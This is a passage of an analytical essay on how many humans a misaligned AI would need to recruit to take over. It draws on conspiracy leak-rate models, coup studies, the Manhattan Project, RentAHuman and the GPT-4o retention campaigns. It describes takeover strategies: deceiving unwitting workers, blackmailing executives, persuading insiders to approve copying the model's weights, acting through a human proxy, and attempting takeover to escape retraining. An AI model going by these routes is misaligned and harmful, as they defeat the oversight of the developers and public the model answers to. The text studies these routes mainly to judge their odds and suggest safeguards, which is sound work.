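To estimate *q*, Grimes used three American scandals that insiders had exposed. PRISM was an internet surveillance programme of the National Security Agency (NSA). In the Tuskegee study, the Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis and withheld effective treatment. The third scandal concerned unsound forensic tests at the FBI. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50 per cent chance of coming out by the time it did, then calculated the lowest leak rate consistent with that assumption.

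| Case | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Leak rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes then used the lowest rate, to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt. To keep the chance of a leak below 5 per cent, a conspiracy could have about 2,500 members if it had to last five years, 1,257 for ten years and 125 for a century. A Moon-landing hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have had a 95 per cent chance of being exposed within four years. With the FBI rate instead, the ten-year limit falls from 1,257 people to about 20.

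Within days, a reader posting as nmrqip (2016) pointed out a mathematical error in the paper, in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. For groups that shrink as members die, Grimes's graphs showed the chance that the secret had already come out rising and then falling, which is impossible because an exposed conspiracy cannot become secret again. Grimes had calculated each point as if the group had always been as small as it was by then. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk over time, which left the results for groups of constant size unchanged. For a one-off event whose participants are 40 years old on average, the correction put the chance of exposure within ten years above 5 per cent once around 1,328 people were involved. The original paper had given a limit of about 650, without the ten-year restriction.

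A more serious objection is that all three conspiracies were exposed. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Ross, 2022) argues that conspiracies that remain hidden may punish leakers more harshly or choose their members more carefully, and that nobody can measure their leak rate while they stay hidden. Grimes concedes that the sample might make the leak rate too high, but thinks his other assumptions more than compensate. The largest is his estimate of how many people knew. For PRISM, he counts the NSA's whole staff, which *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (Robbins, 2017) describes as everyone from the director to the janitor. If only 300 of them knew about the programme, the same calculation gives a leak rate 100 times higher. The two errors bias the leak rate in opposite directions, and three cases are too few to show which is larger.

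The dates are also open to dispute. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes counts the Tuskegee conspiracy only from 1947, when he judges that the study became unethical, although it had deceived its subjects since 1932. Counting all 40 years would lower the Tuskegee leak rate from 4.2 to about 2.6 in a million.

Hagen also rejects the assumption that one leak is enough. In 2006, seven years before Edward Snowden's disclosures, a technician at the telephone company AT&T alleged that it was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Newspapers reported the allegation and Congress got involved, but little changed. Hagen thinks Snowden succeeded where others had failed because he had proof. The recruitment formula also assumes that one report is enough to stop the AI. If only one report in ten is believed, an AI that needs five allies and faces equal rates of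 agreement and reporting has a 62 per cent chance of recruiting them, instead of 3 per cent. Several similar reports would probably be harder to dismiss than one, so an AI that approached large numbers of people could not rely on disbelief for long.

Ross adds that leaks are not independent. Someone who has kept a secret for ten years is probably less likely to reveal it in the next year than a new member is, and senior conspirators can threaten junior ones into silence. An AI that could read its allies' messages might be especially good at this. But one arrest could frighten several people into confessing at once.

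For very large groups, the results also depend on the unit of time. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) applied nearly the same leak rate week by week and found that a secret shared by 886,640 drug company employees would have a 95 per cent chance of coming out within 45 weeks. The original yearly formula gives about three years for the same group, because it caps expected leaks at one per year, however many people know. For groups of a few thousand or fewer, the choice of unit makes little difference.

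The model therefore supports the general conclusion that more people and more time mean more chances for a leak better than it supports any particular limit. Hagen accepts that, all else being equal, a larger conspiracy is more prone to exposure. The model also gives little reassurance that a small group would be exposed. Ross calculates that, at Grimes's lowest leak rate, a conspiracy of 100 people would take about 7,327 years to reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure.

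A takeover plan might not need to stay secret for long. Hagen, drawing on the philosopher David Coady, points out that many conspiracies need secrecy only until they have achieved their purpose. If 1,000 knowing allies had to stay quiet for one year, Grimes's formula would give a 0.4 per cent chance of a leak at the lowest leak rate and about 20 per cent at the highest. But these rates describe people who already belong to an institution and are mostly committed to its secrets, not strangers who have just received an alarming request. Even if 100 people agreed for every one who reported the request, an AI would almost certainly fail to recruit all 1,000. Recruiting a large group of knowing allies therefore looks more dangerous for the plan than keeping them quiet afterwards.

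### People with nothing to report

Both formulas for exposure apply only to people who know there is something to expose. Grimes says that only participants with adequate knowledge of the deception should count towards *N*, though he assumes that all the scientists in a scientific fraud would have that knowledge. Hagen cites the philosopher M Dentith's point that a conspiracy can look big even if few of its members know its aim, and that people can take part without realising it. Unwitting workers know of no plot to report, and they accept the work about as often as people accept ordinary jobs.

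The earlier example involved three knowing allies, two blackmailed executives and 4,000 unwitting factory workers. If people who realise something is wrong are ten times as likely to cooperate as to report it, the AI has a 62 per cent chance of securing all five allies and executives. If the factory workers also knew the purpose of their work, its chance of securing all the people it needs would be effectively zero. By keeping the workers ignorant, the AI only has to offer them wages, rather than persuade them to betray everyone else.

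The workers may not stay ignorant, however. If each of the 4,000 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of discovering the purpose and convincing the authorities, the chance that at least one would do so is 33 per cent. Splitting the work into innocent-looking pieces would lower that risk, but might make the work slower or produce robots whose parts don't fit together. In this scenario, the AI would rely on pay and a believable cover story rather than persuasion.

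### Decisive, marginal or irrelevant

The table classifies the examples by how many percentage points doubling *p* adds to the chance of success. Persuasion is decisive if doubling *p* adds at least 15 points, marginal if it adds between 1 and 15, and irrelevant if it adds less than 1. These cut-offs are arbitrary. All the rows except the last three assume that nobody reports the AI.

| What the plan needs | Change in conversion rate | Chance of success | Persuasion |
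|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of 20 people | 0.001 to 0.002 | 2.0% to 3.9% | Marginal |
| Any one of 1,000 people | 0.001 to 0.002 | 63% to 86% | Decisive |
| Any one of 10,000 people | 0.001 to 0.002 | Almost 100% for both | Irrelevant |
| Five particular people | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.001% to 0.03% | Irrelevant |
| Five particular people | 0.45 to 0.9 | 1.8% to 59% | Decisive |
| 5,000 of a million people | 0.003 to 0.006 | Almost 0% to almost 100% | Decisive |
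| 5,000 of a million people | 0.01 to 0.02 | Almost 100% for both | Irrelevant |
| One ally before any report | Equal to *r*, then double | 50% to 67% | Decisive |
| Five allies before any report | Equal to *r*, then double | 3% to 13% | Marginal |
| 1,000 allies before any report | 100 times *r*, then double | 0.005% to 0.7% | Irrelevant |

Persuasion can be irrelevant because a plan will work anyway or because it will fail anyway, and these two cases have opposite implications for safety. A small gain can also matter when the stakes are as high as human extinction, so a rise in the chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 3,125 would be worrying even though the plan would still nearly always fail.

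A more capable AI might both be more persuasive and need fewer people. Take the plan that needs 1,000 knowing allies and gets 100 agreements for every report. Doubling *p* alone raises its chance of success from 0.005 to 0.7 per cent. Cutting the required number to 100 raises it to 37 per cent, and doing both raises it to 61 per cent. Doubling *p* therefore adds 24 percentage points when the plan needs 100 allies, compared with less than one when it needs 1,000. If the AI needs only one ally, its chance is already 99 per cent, and doubling *p* adds only half a point. As AI systems become more capable, their persuasiveness could therefore become more important to a takeover for a while and then matter very little.

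## Takeovers that need only a handful of insiders

In some accounts, a takeover needs only a few people because those people already direct the work of many others. A general's order moves a division, and a chief executive's decision changes what a company builds. An AI that wins over one of them also gets the help of their subordinates without having to approach them. But few people hold such posts, and an AI that needs several particular ones is unlikely to win them all over. If each of k people independently agrees with probability p, the chance that all of them agree is p^k.

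### Backing several people or winning over one

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* uses history to argue that an AI could take power through a human proxy. Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon Bonaparte each gained control of a large state with only human abilities, so an AI that was better at politics could presumably help somebody else do it. Dictators depend on other powerful people, but the essay points out that they could still order their subjects to build whatever the military needed, as Stalin did with the atomic bomb. An AI that wanted factories and robots so that it could later do without people might need no more power than that.

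The objection that these dictators were lucky is harder to dismiss. Lenin failed for years before war created an opening for him. The essay argues that an AI could also spend years failing, and could back many people at once and put more effort into those who made progress. Lenin and Hitler also wrote about their plans years before carrying them out, which suggests that they did not gain power through luck alone. But a list of successful dictators leaves out everyone who tried and failed. Suppose, for illustration, that one ambitious politician in 10,000 ends up with that much power. An AI that backed 100 of them without improving their odds would have about a 1 per cent chance of success. To have a 50 per cent chance, it would have to make each of them about 69 times more likely to succeed. The careers of past dictators cannot show whether an AI could do that.

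The essay also argues that willing helpers already exist. It cites "AI psychosis", in which chatbot users develop delusions and some wreck their lives while acting in an AI's interests. It concedes that these people are probably more mentally ill than average. They are also unlikely to run an army or an AI company. One reader commented that the young engineers and security experts who would be most useful to an AI seem surprisingly resistant to becoming attached to one.

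A single AI company head could be more useful to a misaligned AI than many politicians. The leading companies' models write code that runs almost everywhere, so a company head who cooperated with an AI could let it spread spyware through that code. The company's chat service would also put the AI in touch with almost a billion people. According to the essay, company heads are likely to be unusually easy to win over, because the job attracts people who think AI will turn out well and because people tend to favour what they helped to create. It is therefore plausible that a company head would trust an AI too much. They would still have to give it dangerous access, but if they believed it was safe, they could do so without realising what the access was for.

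There is little direct evidence on how insiders respond to such requests. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) reports that in July 2026, during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI agent asked a real maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, and the maintainer refused. In a survey by the same researchers, at the research organisation FAR.AI, eight experts disagreed about which insider scenario was riskiest, largely because they judged the effect of persuasion differently.

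### A human takeover for comparison

Alex Kastner has worked out a similar route in more detail, but for a human takeover, in which the AI does what the head of the leading American AI company wants. This executive fears that the government will push him aside. He uses an unmonitored AI to alter the training of the company's next models so that they secretly serve him. He already has most of the permissions he needs, and a few submissive employees grant him the rest because he tells them he is investigating spies.

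The government then puts the company under a committee and takes away the chief's special access, but by now the models work for him. They exaggerate the risks to committee members who consider grabbing more power for themselves, and so talk them out of it. They advise every ambitious politician and write their speeches, but do better work for the chief and his allies. They also tilt social media feeds in his favour. A politician close to him wins the presidency and appoints him as an adviser, and over time the president keeps only the formal authority.

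In this story, one person knows the plan and a few insiders help without understanding it. Everyone else, from the committee to Congress and the public, goes along. Kastner points out that outsiders could not easily distinguish this from a case in which the AI exploits the chief and later turns on him. In that case, the chief would also count as a collaborator, and the rest of the count would stay the same.

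One reader doubted that subtle manipulation could improve the chief's odds more than tenfold, for example from 1:1,000 to 1:100. The same reader accepted that an AI with wildly superhuman political skill would probably succeed, so the dispute is mostly about how skilled the AI would be. Another reader objected that there is plenty of research on nudging large groups, but no evidence that an AI could get a chosen individual to take a particular step. The scenario requires the AI to do both. It also starts with a man who is already rich, prominent and in charge of the most advanced AI, and a misaligned AI would first have to win such a person over.

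### Why a small force can seize a state

Coups are the closest historical test of whether a few insiders are enough. *Coup d'État* (Luttwak, 2016) defines a coup as the infiltration of "a small but critical segment of the state apparatus", which the plotters then use to remove the government's control over the rest. This works because large bureaucracies behave somewhat like machines. Officials and soldiers follow standard procedures and carry out an order if it comes from the right source at the right level. Plotters who seize the posts that orders come from can therefore direct people who never chose to support them.

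The plotters have to win over some of the armed forces but only need to keep the others from intervening. Speed helps because units on distant bases need time to gather and move, and cautious politicians and officers wait to see who is winning. As long as nobody knows who the plotters are, no faction has a clear reason to oppose them. A delay gives opponents time to identify them and join forces. Time's *How to Seize a Country*, an article about Luttwak's book, gives figures for two successful coups.

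| Coup | Soldiers who took part | Whole army | Share | Other soldiers per participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana, 1966 | 500 | 10,000 | 5% | 19 |
| South Korea, 1961 | 3,500 | 600,000 | 0.6% | 170 |

Even the smaller force is far more than a handful. But most of the 500 soldiers in Ghana presumably followed their officers, so the plotters would have had to persuade fewer than 500 people. An AI might need to persuade only the officers, or nobody if machines had replaced the soldiers. The last column shows how many soldiers had to stand aside for each one who acted. In South Korea, nearly 600,000 soldiers did not stop 3,500 from taking power.

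People outside the army can also obstruct a coup. When General Lavr Kornilov tried to seize the Russian capital in 1917, the railway workers' union refused to run his troop trains. Luttwak advises plotters to identify such groups in advance. The number of people whose cooperation a takeover requires can therefore include union or church leaders who only have to not interfere.

Plotters often get this passive cooperation because they promise to leave most things as they are. Luttwak thinks they can stay in power only if the groups that supported the old order accept the new one. A misaligned AI might struggle to make that promise in its own name. If it acted through a human proxy, officials could believe they were witnessing an ordinary change of government.

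### Why everyone else stands aside

The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that both sides in a coup want to rule the country without ruining it in a civil war, so they limit their use of force, and the side that expects to lose usually gives up. Orbach's review of the book, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), contrasts this explanation with Luttwak's emphasis on tactics and strength. Singh interviewed officers from both sides of coups in Ghana. Most told him that they joined whichever side looked likely to win, to protect themselves and their soldiers, and that their political views had little to do with the choice.

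Game theorists call this a coordination problem, because each person's best choice depends on what the others do. A simple version shows how it works. Suppose an officer would suffer a loss *G* if he joined a coup that failed, and a loss *C* if he opposed one that succeeded. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability *q*, joining costs him (1 − q)G on average and opposing it costs him qC. He does better by joining when

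q > G/(G + C)

If both sides would punish him equally, he joins when he thinks the coup is more likely than not to succeed. If the government would punish him three times as harshly as the plotters would, he joins only if he is more than 75 per cent confident of its success. The formula does not include his opinion of the government.

Now suppose there are 100 commanders who face equal punishments, and each estimates the coup's chance of success as the share of commanders who have joined. If they can see that five have joined, the other 95 stay loyal. If a broadcast convinces them that 60 have joined, they all join, even if the claim was false when it was broadcast. Singh therefore advises plotters to use their first broadcast to announce that they have already won, not to argue that their cause is just.

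An AI in this position would mainly need to change what officers believed about one another, which could be much easier than changing their loyalties. The officers' decisions would also be strongly correlated, so the AI would not have to succeed with each of them separately. But officers' beliefs about one another also protect established democracies, where they expect their colleagues to stay loyal.

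The Soviet coup of August 1991 illustrates both points. According to Singh, the plotters had much more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting in large numbers. The plotters came to doubt that anyone would obey them and called off their attack on the parliament at the last moment, and the coup failed.

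Orbach accepts the basic theory but doubts some of Singh's conclusions. Seven of the eight coups that Singh examined closely took place in Ghana, and his larger dataset starts only in 1950. Orbach also doubts Singh's conclusion that ideology does not matter. When German officers tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944, both sides assumed that soldiers would not follow the plotters while he was alive. Once it was clear he had survived, the plotters' assurances that the whole army supported them no longer sounded credible. An AI might likewise find some claims about other people's intentions too implausible to spread.

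Singh also gives little weight to civilians and street protests. In Turkey in 2016, plotters seized a major television station and announced their success, as Singh would have recommended. But President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone, crowds surrounded the tanks, and every major opposition party condemned the coup. Orbach concludes that plotters in a modern country can no longer silence the other side and will have to out-argue it, partly by making its news look fake. An AI that wrote much of what people read would have an advantage there, unless its opponents had similar tools.

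### What success rates measure

About half of all coup attempts succeed. *coups and regimes*, using data from the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, counts 491 attempts since 1950, or roughly one per country every 25 years. Success rates vary widely between countries. Plotters succeeded in 9 of 13 attempts in Haiti, 7 of 20 in Argentina and none of 13 in Venezuela.

However, an AI with a few military allies would not necessarily have an even chance of success. Plotters choose when to act, and many plots presumably collapse before anyone attempts a coup. In *When Coups Win*, Capozza (2026) argues that the success rate shows how much risk plotters will accept but little about the governments they attack. If the loss from failure is as large as the gain from success, it makes sense to act once the chance of success reaches 50 per cent, but if the loss is only a ninth of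 the gain, the threshold falls to 10 per cent.

An AI might accept worse odds than a human plotter, who could be executed for failing. If it expected its developers to retrain it soon, it might have little to lose by attempting a takeover with a low chance of success. Ten independent attempts at 10 per cent each would have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success, but only if early failures did not lead people to restrict or shut down the AI. An AI under less time pressure would wait for better odds.

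Capozza also argues that a coup's success depends on weapons, command and closeness to the centre of power rather than on numbers in themselves. Singh similarly finds that coups led by senior generals succeed more often than those led by junior officers, and Australian Outlook describes the correlation between rank and success as high. An AI would therefore gain more from one general than from many lieutenants. But a country has far fewer generals, so the AI would have fewer people to try if the first one refused, and any general it approached could do more to stop it than a lieutenant could.

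### Rivals and institutions that adapt

Luttwak says the most important precaution governments have learned from earlier coups is to divide armed force between separate organisations so that none has a monopoly. Rulers may keep a presidential guard strong enough to fight the regular army, and discourage officers in different services from even attending the same birthday party. In 1977 South Korea did the reverse, merging three military security agencies into one under American pressure to coordinate better against North Korean raids. Two years later, after the assassination of President Park Chung Hee, the general in charge of the merged agency used it to take power. Luttwak thinks the general could not have done so if the three agencies had still been competing.

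Many rulers also spy on their own forces. Coup plotters have to discuss their roles and who will get which job beforehand, and an agent can listen in or join them. Agents sometimes start a false plot to find out who is tempted. Before its civil war, Syria had five competing intelligence services to spy on its forces, partly so that each would fear exposure by the others. In such a system, an AI could not trust an officer's agreement, because the officer might be an informer. If the AI spoke to each person separately, its allies would not have to meet, but someone monitoring its messages could discover the whole network at once.

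These defences are expensive, and armies whose units cannot talk to each other fight badly. Forethought recommends a similar defence for AI, in which governments buy military AI systems from several independent suppliers and make sure that no single person can direct enough of them to stage a coup. That would help against a misaligned AI only if the different systems did not side with one another.

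The objection recounted in the persuasion essay is that society adapts to anyone who tries to seize power. That fits this record fairly well, but the essay replies that such resistance has repeatedly failed against "political geniuses during trying times", and that AI itself may bring such times by causing mass unemployment. Readers disagreed about what would happen if persuasive AI became widely available. One expected more people to compete for power, which would spread it more evenly. Another thought power might all go to the few who owned the most expensive machines. Kastner's scenario assumes that one company stays well ahead of its rivals, which makes the second outcome more likely.

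### Office-holders who can lose their power

Winning over an office-holder is useful only while other people respect the office. Luttwak thinks plotters could carry out a coup in the United Kingdom but would probably not stay in power for long, because many people there take an active part in politics and officials understand the legal basis of government. Even people who disliked the old government would have reasons to defend the principle that governments must come to power legally. He thinks officials in the most advanced countries also judge which orders are proper, so they carry out orders less automatically. This kind of resistance doesn't require democracy. In communist Yugoslavia, decades of increasingly open debate taught people to question orders, which made them more likely to resist a coup.

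A higher authority can also overrule insiders. In February 1936, more than a thousand Japanese soldiers led by junior officers occupied much of central Tokyo. Orbach recounts that the army's leaders were divided at first and some undecided officers seemed to think the rebels would win. Then the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard against it himself. The rebels' senior sympathisers could not openly defy a ruler they regarded as divine, and the revolt ended within days. An AI that had won over several generals would have faced the same problem.

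Companies have similar checks. Levy and colleagues note that a research director may lack the authority to make a decision alone, so persuading the director may achieve nothing. A board can dismiss a chief executive who starts giving strange orders.

But removing a person does not always undo what they did. In Kastner's scenario, the committee strips the chief of his special access too late, because he has already changed the models and they pass the change on to their successors. An AI that needed an insider to keep giving unusual orders for months would be vulnerable to a dismissal or a veto, while one that needed a single approval, such as permission to copy itself to an outside server, would only have to avoid notice until it had finished.

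### When several people must approve

Shared authority can make insider plans much harder. Levy and colleagues suggest requiring several people to authorise a transfer of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. Suppose each authorised person has a 20 per cent chance of giving in to an AI's persuasion, independently of the others. The AI's chance of getting a transfer approved is 20 per cent if it needs one particular person's approval, but 0.8 per cent if three particular people must all agree.

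However, if any two out of five people can approve the transfer, the AI's chance is 26 per cent, which is higher than with a single gatekeeper, because it can try someone else when one person refuses. Each person it approaches might also report it. If each is as likely to report the AI as to agree, and one report ends the attempt, its chance under the two-out-of-five rule falls to 17 per cent. Requiring more signatures therefore works best when few people are eligible to sign, or when each of them is likely to report a suspicious request.

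All these figures assume that people decide independently. In Kastner's scenario, every member of the oversight committee consults the same AI, which gives each of them reasons not to act. If the three approvers relied on one AI's advice and always reached the same conclusion, its chance of persuading all three would rise from 0.8 back to 20 per cent. Rulers who fear coups try to keep their security services independent by forbidding contact between them. A committee that oversees AI could try to keep its members' judgments independent by getting advice from different AI systems, or from people who do not use AI to form their views.

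### From one company or state to the world

Most successful coups give their leaders control of only one country. Taking over a company gives even less power, because the company can lose its licences, data centres or customers if the government discovers the takeover. The persuasion essay responds that a leading AI company has unusual reach because so many other organisations use its code. That reach would help an AI spy on foreign governments and sabotage them, but it would not make their soldiers obey it.

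Forethought argues that AI could make a national coup much more important than it used to be. If AI progress became very fast, the leading country might gain extreme dominance over all the others, and whoever controlled that country could then control the world. This depends on the size of the lead. In Kastner's scenario, which is designed to show a successful takeover, the American company has the most powerful AI, but China has a weaker one that is still superintelligent. The two sides divide Earth and space between them, so the chief wins only part of the world.

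A misaligned AI might find it easier or harder than a human dictator would to take over other countries. If those countries ran copies of the same AI, it might have allies there from the start. If they ran different systems, it would face rivals about as capable as itself, each with its own human supporters. Taking over the leading country openly would also warn everyone else.

In the comments on the persuasion essay, one reader asked what an AI could do with its new power if it still needed people to run civilisation. Another replied that it would convince everyone that AI was now safe, speed up the deployment of robots, and take over once the robots could do the work. Until then, it would need far more people than the few insiders who gave it influence.

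## Takeovers that need thousands of workers or followers

An AI that has won over a few insiders may still need thousands of people to lay cables, assemble robots and repair machines until robots can do that work. It could hire unwitting workers, or attract followers who help because they want the AI to do well. Large secret projects have used hired labour before. Some AI systems already have followers, but so far these people have given little help that would be useful in a takeover.

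### Two scenarios with a human workforce

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes a story about an AI called Sable that escapes from the company that trained it. Sable acquires money and gets people to act for it through payment, deception and blackmail. Few of these people understand what they are working for. Sable then spreads an engineered disease that causes cancers. Governments and companies, short of workers and desperate for treatments, give AI systems more computing power and build more robots. Sable needs civilisation to keep running until those robots can replace people, so it doesn't kill everyone right away. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect events to follow this path in detail.

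In the story, the AI's early helpers do odd or criminal jobs for an employer they can't identify, and there may not be many of them. Its later helpers are a large part of the world's workforce, doing legal and apparently useful jobs. To show that some people would also help an AI knowingly, the book cites Truth Terminal, a chatbot with an account on X whose followers sent it cryptocurrency. Those gifts show that some people will give money to an entertaining experiment, which is a much smaller commitment than helping to hide a crime.

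In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, nearly all of this labour is done openly. In the version that ends in takeover, American leaders trust a misaligned AI and set up special economic zones where it can build factories with little regulation. Car plants switch to making robots, and output reaches about a million a month. Once the AIs no longer need people, they kill almost everyone with biological weapons.

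The scenario does not give the total number of workers involved. Vehicle and parts manufacturing employs about a million people in the United States, so converting a tenth of the industry would involve around 100,000. All of them would know that an AI was directing the work, but they would be unwitting workers because they would think the AI was working for their government. The AI would have to deceive the leaders who approved the zones, and the factories would then recruit in the usual way.

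### What wages can buy

Suppose an AI needs 5,000 workers for two years and pays each $50,000 a year, for a total of $500 million. A more persuasive job advertisement might fill the posts sooner, but so might a 10 per cent pay rise, which would cost another $50 million. Persuasion matters more with the people who make the workforce look legitimate, such as the owner of the company, its bank and the officials who grant its permits.

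The AI could hide the purpose of the work by having one firm make motors, another write control software, and a third assemble what looks like a warehouse robot. Each firm could truthfully say what it did if asked. But workers who are there only for the money can leave for a better offer, and have no reason to stay once the job looks dangerous.

### The Manhattan Project

The American programme to build the first atomic bombs shows that pay and divided tasks can get many people to work on a project without knowing its purpose. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak in 1944, and turnover was high, so roughly half a million worked on it at some point. In August 1945, Life magazine estimated that a few dozen people had understood the whole project and perhaps a thousand more had known that it involved atoms, together less than 1 per cent of the peak workforce. The estimate may be low,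 since many scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory knew they were designing a bomb, but even 5,000 informed people would have been under 4 per cent.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted people to know only what they needed for their own jobs. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women, many of them just out of school, operated machines that separated uranium for the bomb. They watched dials and turned knobs to keep the needles in range, without knowing what the machines produced. In one trial, they outproduced a team of scientists.

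Keeping workers ignorant also caused problems. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that staff at Oak Ridge were storing uranium in dangerous quantities because nobody had told them what it could do. At Los Alamos, he got permission to tell a group of young soldiers what their calculations were for. They had solved three problems in the previous nine months, and they solved nine in the next three months, partly by inventing better methods. An AI could prevent some such accidents by supervising every step, but it would lose the ideas that people contribute when they understand a project and care about it.

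The project also had advantages that a misaligned AI would lack. The government could take land, claim scarce materials and threaten to imprison people who talked. Newspapers cooperated with wartime censors. When Senator Harry Truman's committee began asking about the spending in 1943, the Secretary of War persuaded him to drop the matter. Security officers dealt with more than a thousand cases of loose talk. None of these cases stopped the work, because the authorities an employee might have alerted were running the project. Those authorities could shut down a secret AI project if an employee reported it.

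Even with this backing, the project couldn't stop Klaus Fuchs and other spies from passing details of the bomb to the Soviet Union. The Americans still finished the bomb, but an AI might be stopped if a rival government learned of its plans. High turnover would add to the danger, since former workers can talk too. An AI in the position described in *AI 2027* would avoid most of these difficulties because the state would be protecting its factories.

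### RentAHuman

AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, can already hire people for errands through the website RentAHuman. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* reports that Alex Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched the site on 1 February 2026 and woke up to 130 applicants. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that more than 776,000 people had signed up by July, according to the platform's own count.

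The site has far more registered workers than jobs. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined all 303 job postings visible on 20 February, when the site claimed about 539,000 registered workers, or nearly 1,800 per posting. Some postings wanted hundreds of people, so the 303 offered 12,049 places, or one for every 45 registered workers. These multiple places per posting probably explain why Semafor reported more than 11,000 job ads that month. The study gives two inconsistent totals for the places filled, but both are below 3 per cent of those offered.

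The median pay was $25 per worker. Software posted 99 of the 303 jobs, or 32.7 per cent, through channels that let programs use the site directly. A person can write a program that posts jobs, so this doesn't show that an AI chose to hire anyone. Workers know little about their employers. The site labelled the poster as "human" for 300 of the jobs, including all 99 that software posted.

Some of the jobs resemble small pieces of a larger plan. Mehta and Deshkumar found an automated system that asked workers to phone a public library and send their answers back to a program. A dubious posting for people to create email accounts in bulk drew 87 applications, and another for help with one-time passcodes, which protect online accounts, drew 79. Applying takes little effort, and some applicants may not have realised that anything was wrong. Still, an AI would probably not have to be very persuasive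 to find someone to run a suspicious errand.

Later figures suggest modest growth. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, found 980 listings on RentAHuman on 31 May and one across two rival sites. Of the 779 listings across these sites that asked someone to do a task, 72 were labelled as coming from an agent or bot and 676 as coming from a human. Over half had already been cancelled, and about 49 per cent called for some action in the physical world.

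RentAHuman, a site where AI agents hire people, shows that people are willing to take one-off jobs from software. But a robot factory needs thousands of people to turn up every day for months, and there is no sign that the site has supplied such a workforce. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes a reporter who offered his services for $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days, though one agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers. An AI that wanted thousands of workers would do better to set up or control an ordinary company.

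### Legal responsibility when an AI hires people

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) examines who would be guilty if an AI agent divided a crime among hired workers. Under the English law principle of innocent agency, if a planner tricks someone into committing a crime and that person lacks the guilty mind needed for a conviction, the law treats the planner as the offender. If the planner is an AI, there may be nobody to convict, because an AI cannot be a criminal offender under current law, the user might not have asked for a crime, and the developer might not have foreseen one.

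Krook compares several kinds of participant across five situations, including an AI that goes beyond its instructions and a group of AIs that recruit one another. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* counts 20 combinations of participant and situation. Only one, in which a user deliberately gets the AI to commit a crime, leads directly to criminal liability. In ten others, liability depends on what a person knew or intended, and the remaining nine produce none. The gap in liability is widest when the AI is misaligned or several AIs are involved, the cases most relevant to a takeover.

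Krook proposes making users and workers strictly liable for commonly known risks, so prosecutors would not have to prove intent. Developers would also be liable for some serious harms. Punishment would not deter an AI that expected to take power, but the threat of it could make workers ask who was employing them and refuse more jobs. But a worker who discovered the truth halfway through might keep quiet for fear of prosecution, unless the law protected people who came forward.

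### The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

Paying people does not make them loyal, but some people have defended an AI system without being paid. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed access to GPT-4o. Users protested, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days. OpenAI (2026) explained that some paying users had needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

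A second campaign began when OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. A petition had over 13,000 signatures by 2 February (PiunikaWeb, 2026) and passed 22,000 after the retirement (razomua.media, *Over 22,000 signatures to keep GPT‑4o*). *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 original posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026. One person can post hundreds of times, so this figure doesn't show how many people took part.

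PiunikaWeb also reports that, according to OpenAI, only 0.1 per cent of daily users still relied on the model. If ChatGPT had 190 million daily users, an estimate from 2025, that would be 190,000 people. The number of petition signatures would be about a ninth of that, although former and occasional users could sign too.

Campaigners signed petitions, posted online and issued a press release accusing OpenAI of a breach of trust. Their reasons were mostly personal. Wu found that they valued relationships and habits built up over long use, and doubted that newer models were adequate replacements. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the first protest, sorted 1,482 posts by whether they complained of lost choice, claimed rights or expressed grief. People can object to a company in all of these ways without wanting an AI to hold power.

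The first campaign nevertheless kept the model in ChatGPT for about six more months. An AI that expected its developers to replace it could use the extra time. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays one researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally attuned can lead its users to oppose its retirement. GPT-4o would not have needed to plan this, since people often defend products they are attached to. The second campaign failed to stop the retirement, although GPT-4o remained available to software developers, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

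Most of this help was legal and required little of each person. *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, a forum post written with AI assistance, alleges that some users sent death threats to OpenAI employees. Threats are a crime, but a plan that depended on thousands of workers would need them to take risks repeatedly and follow instructions. A British court case shows how hard it can be to tell whether a chatbot has persuaded someone to take such a risk. Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II, after a chatbot encouraged him. The judge accepted that the encouragement influenced him, but Help Net Security notes that his intention to kill predated the conversations.

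### Users who spread AI personas

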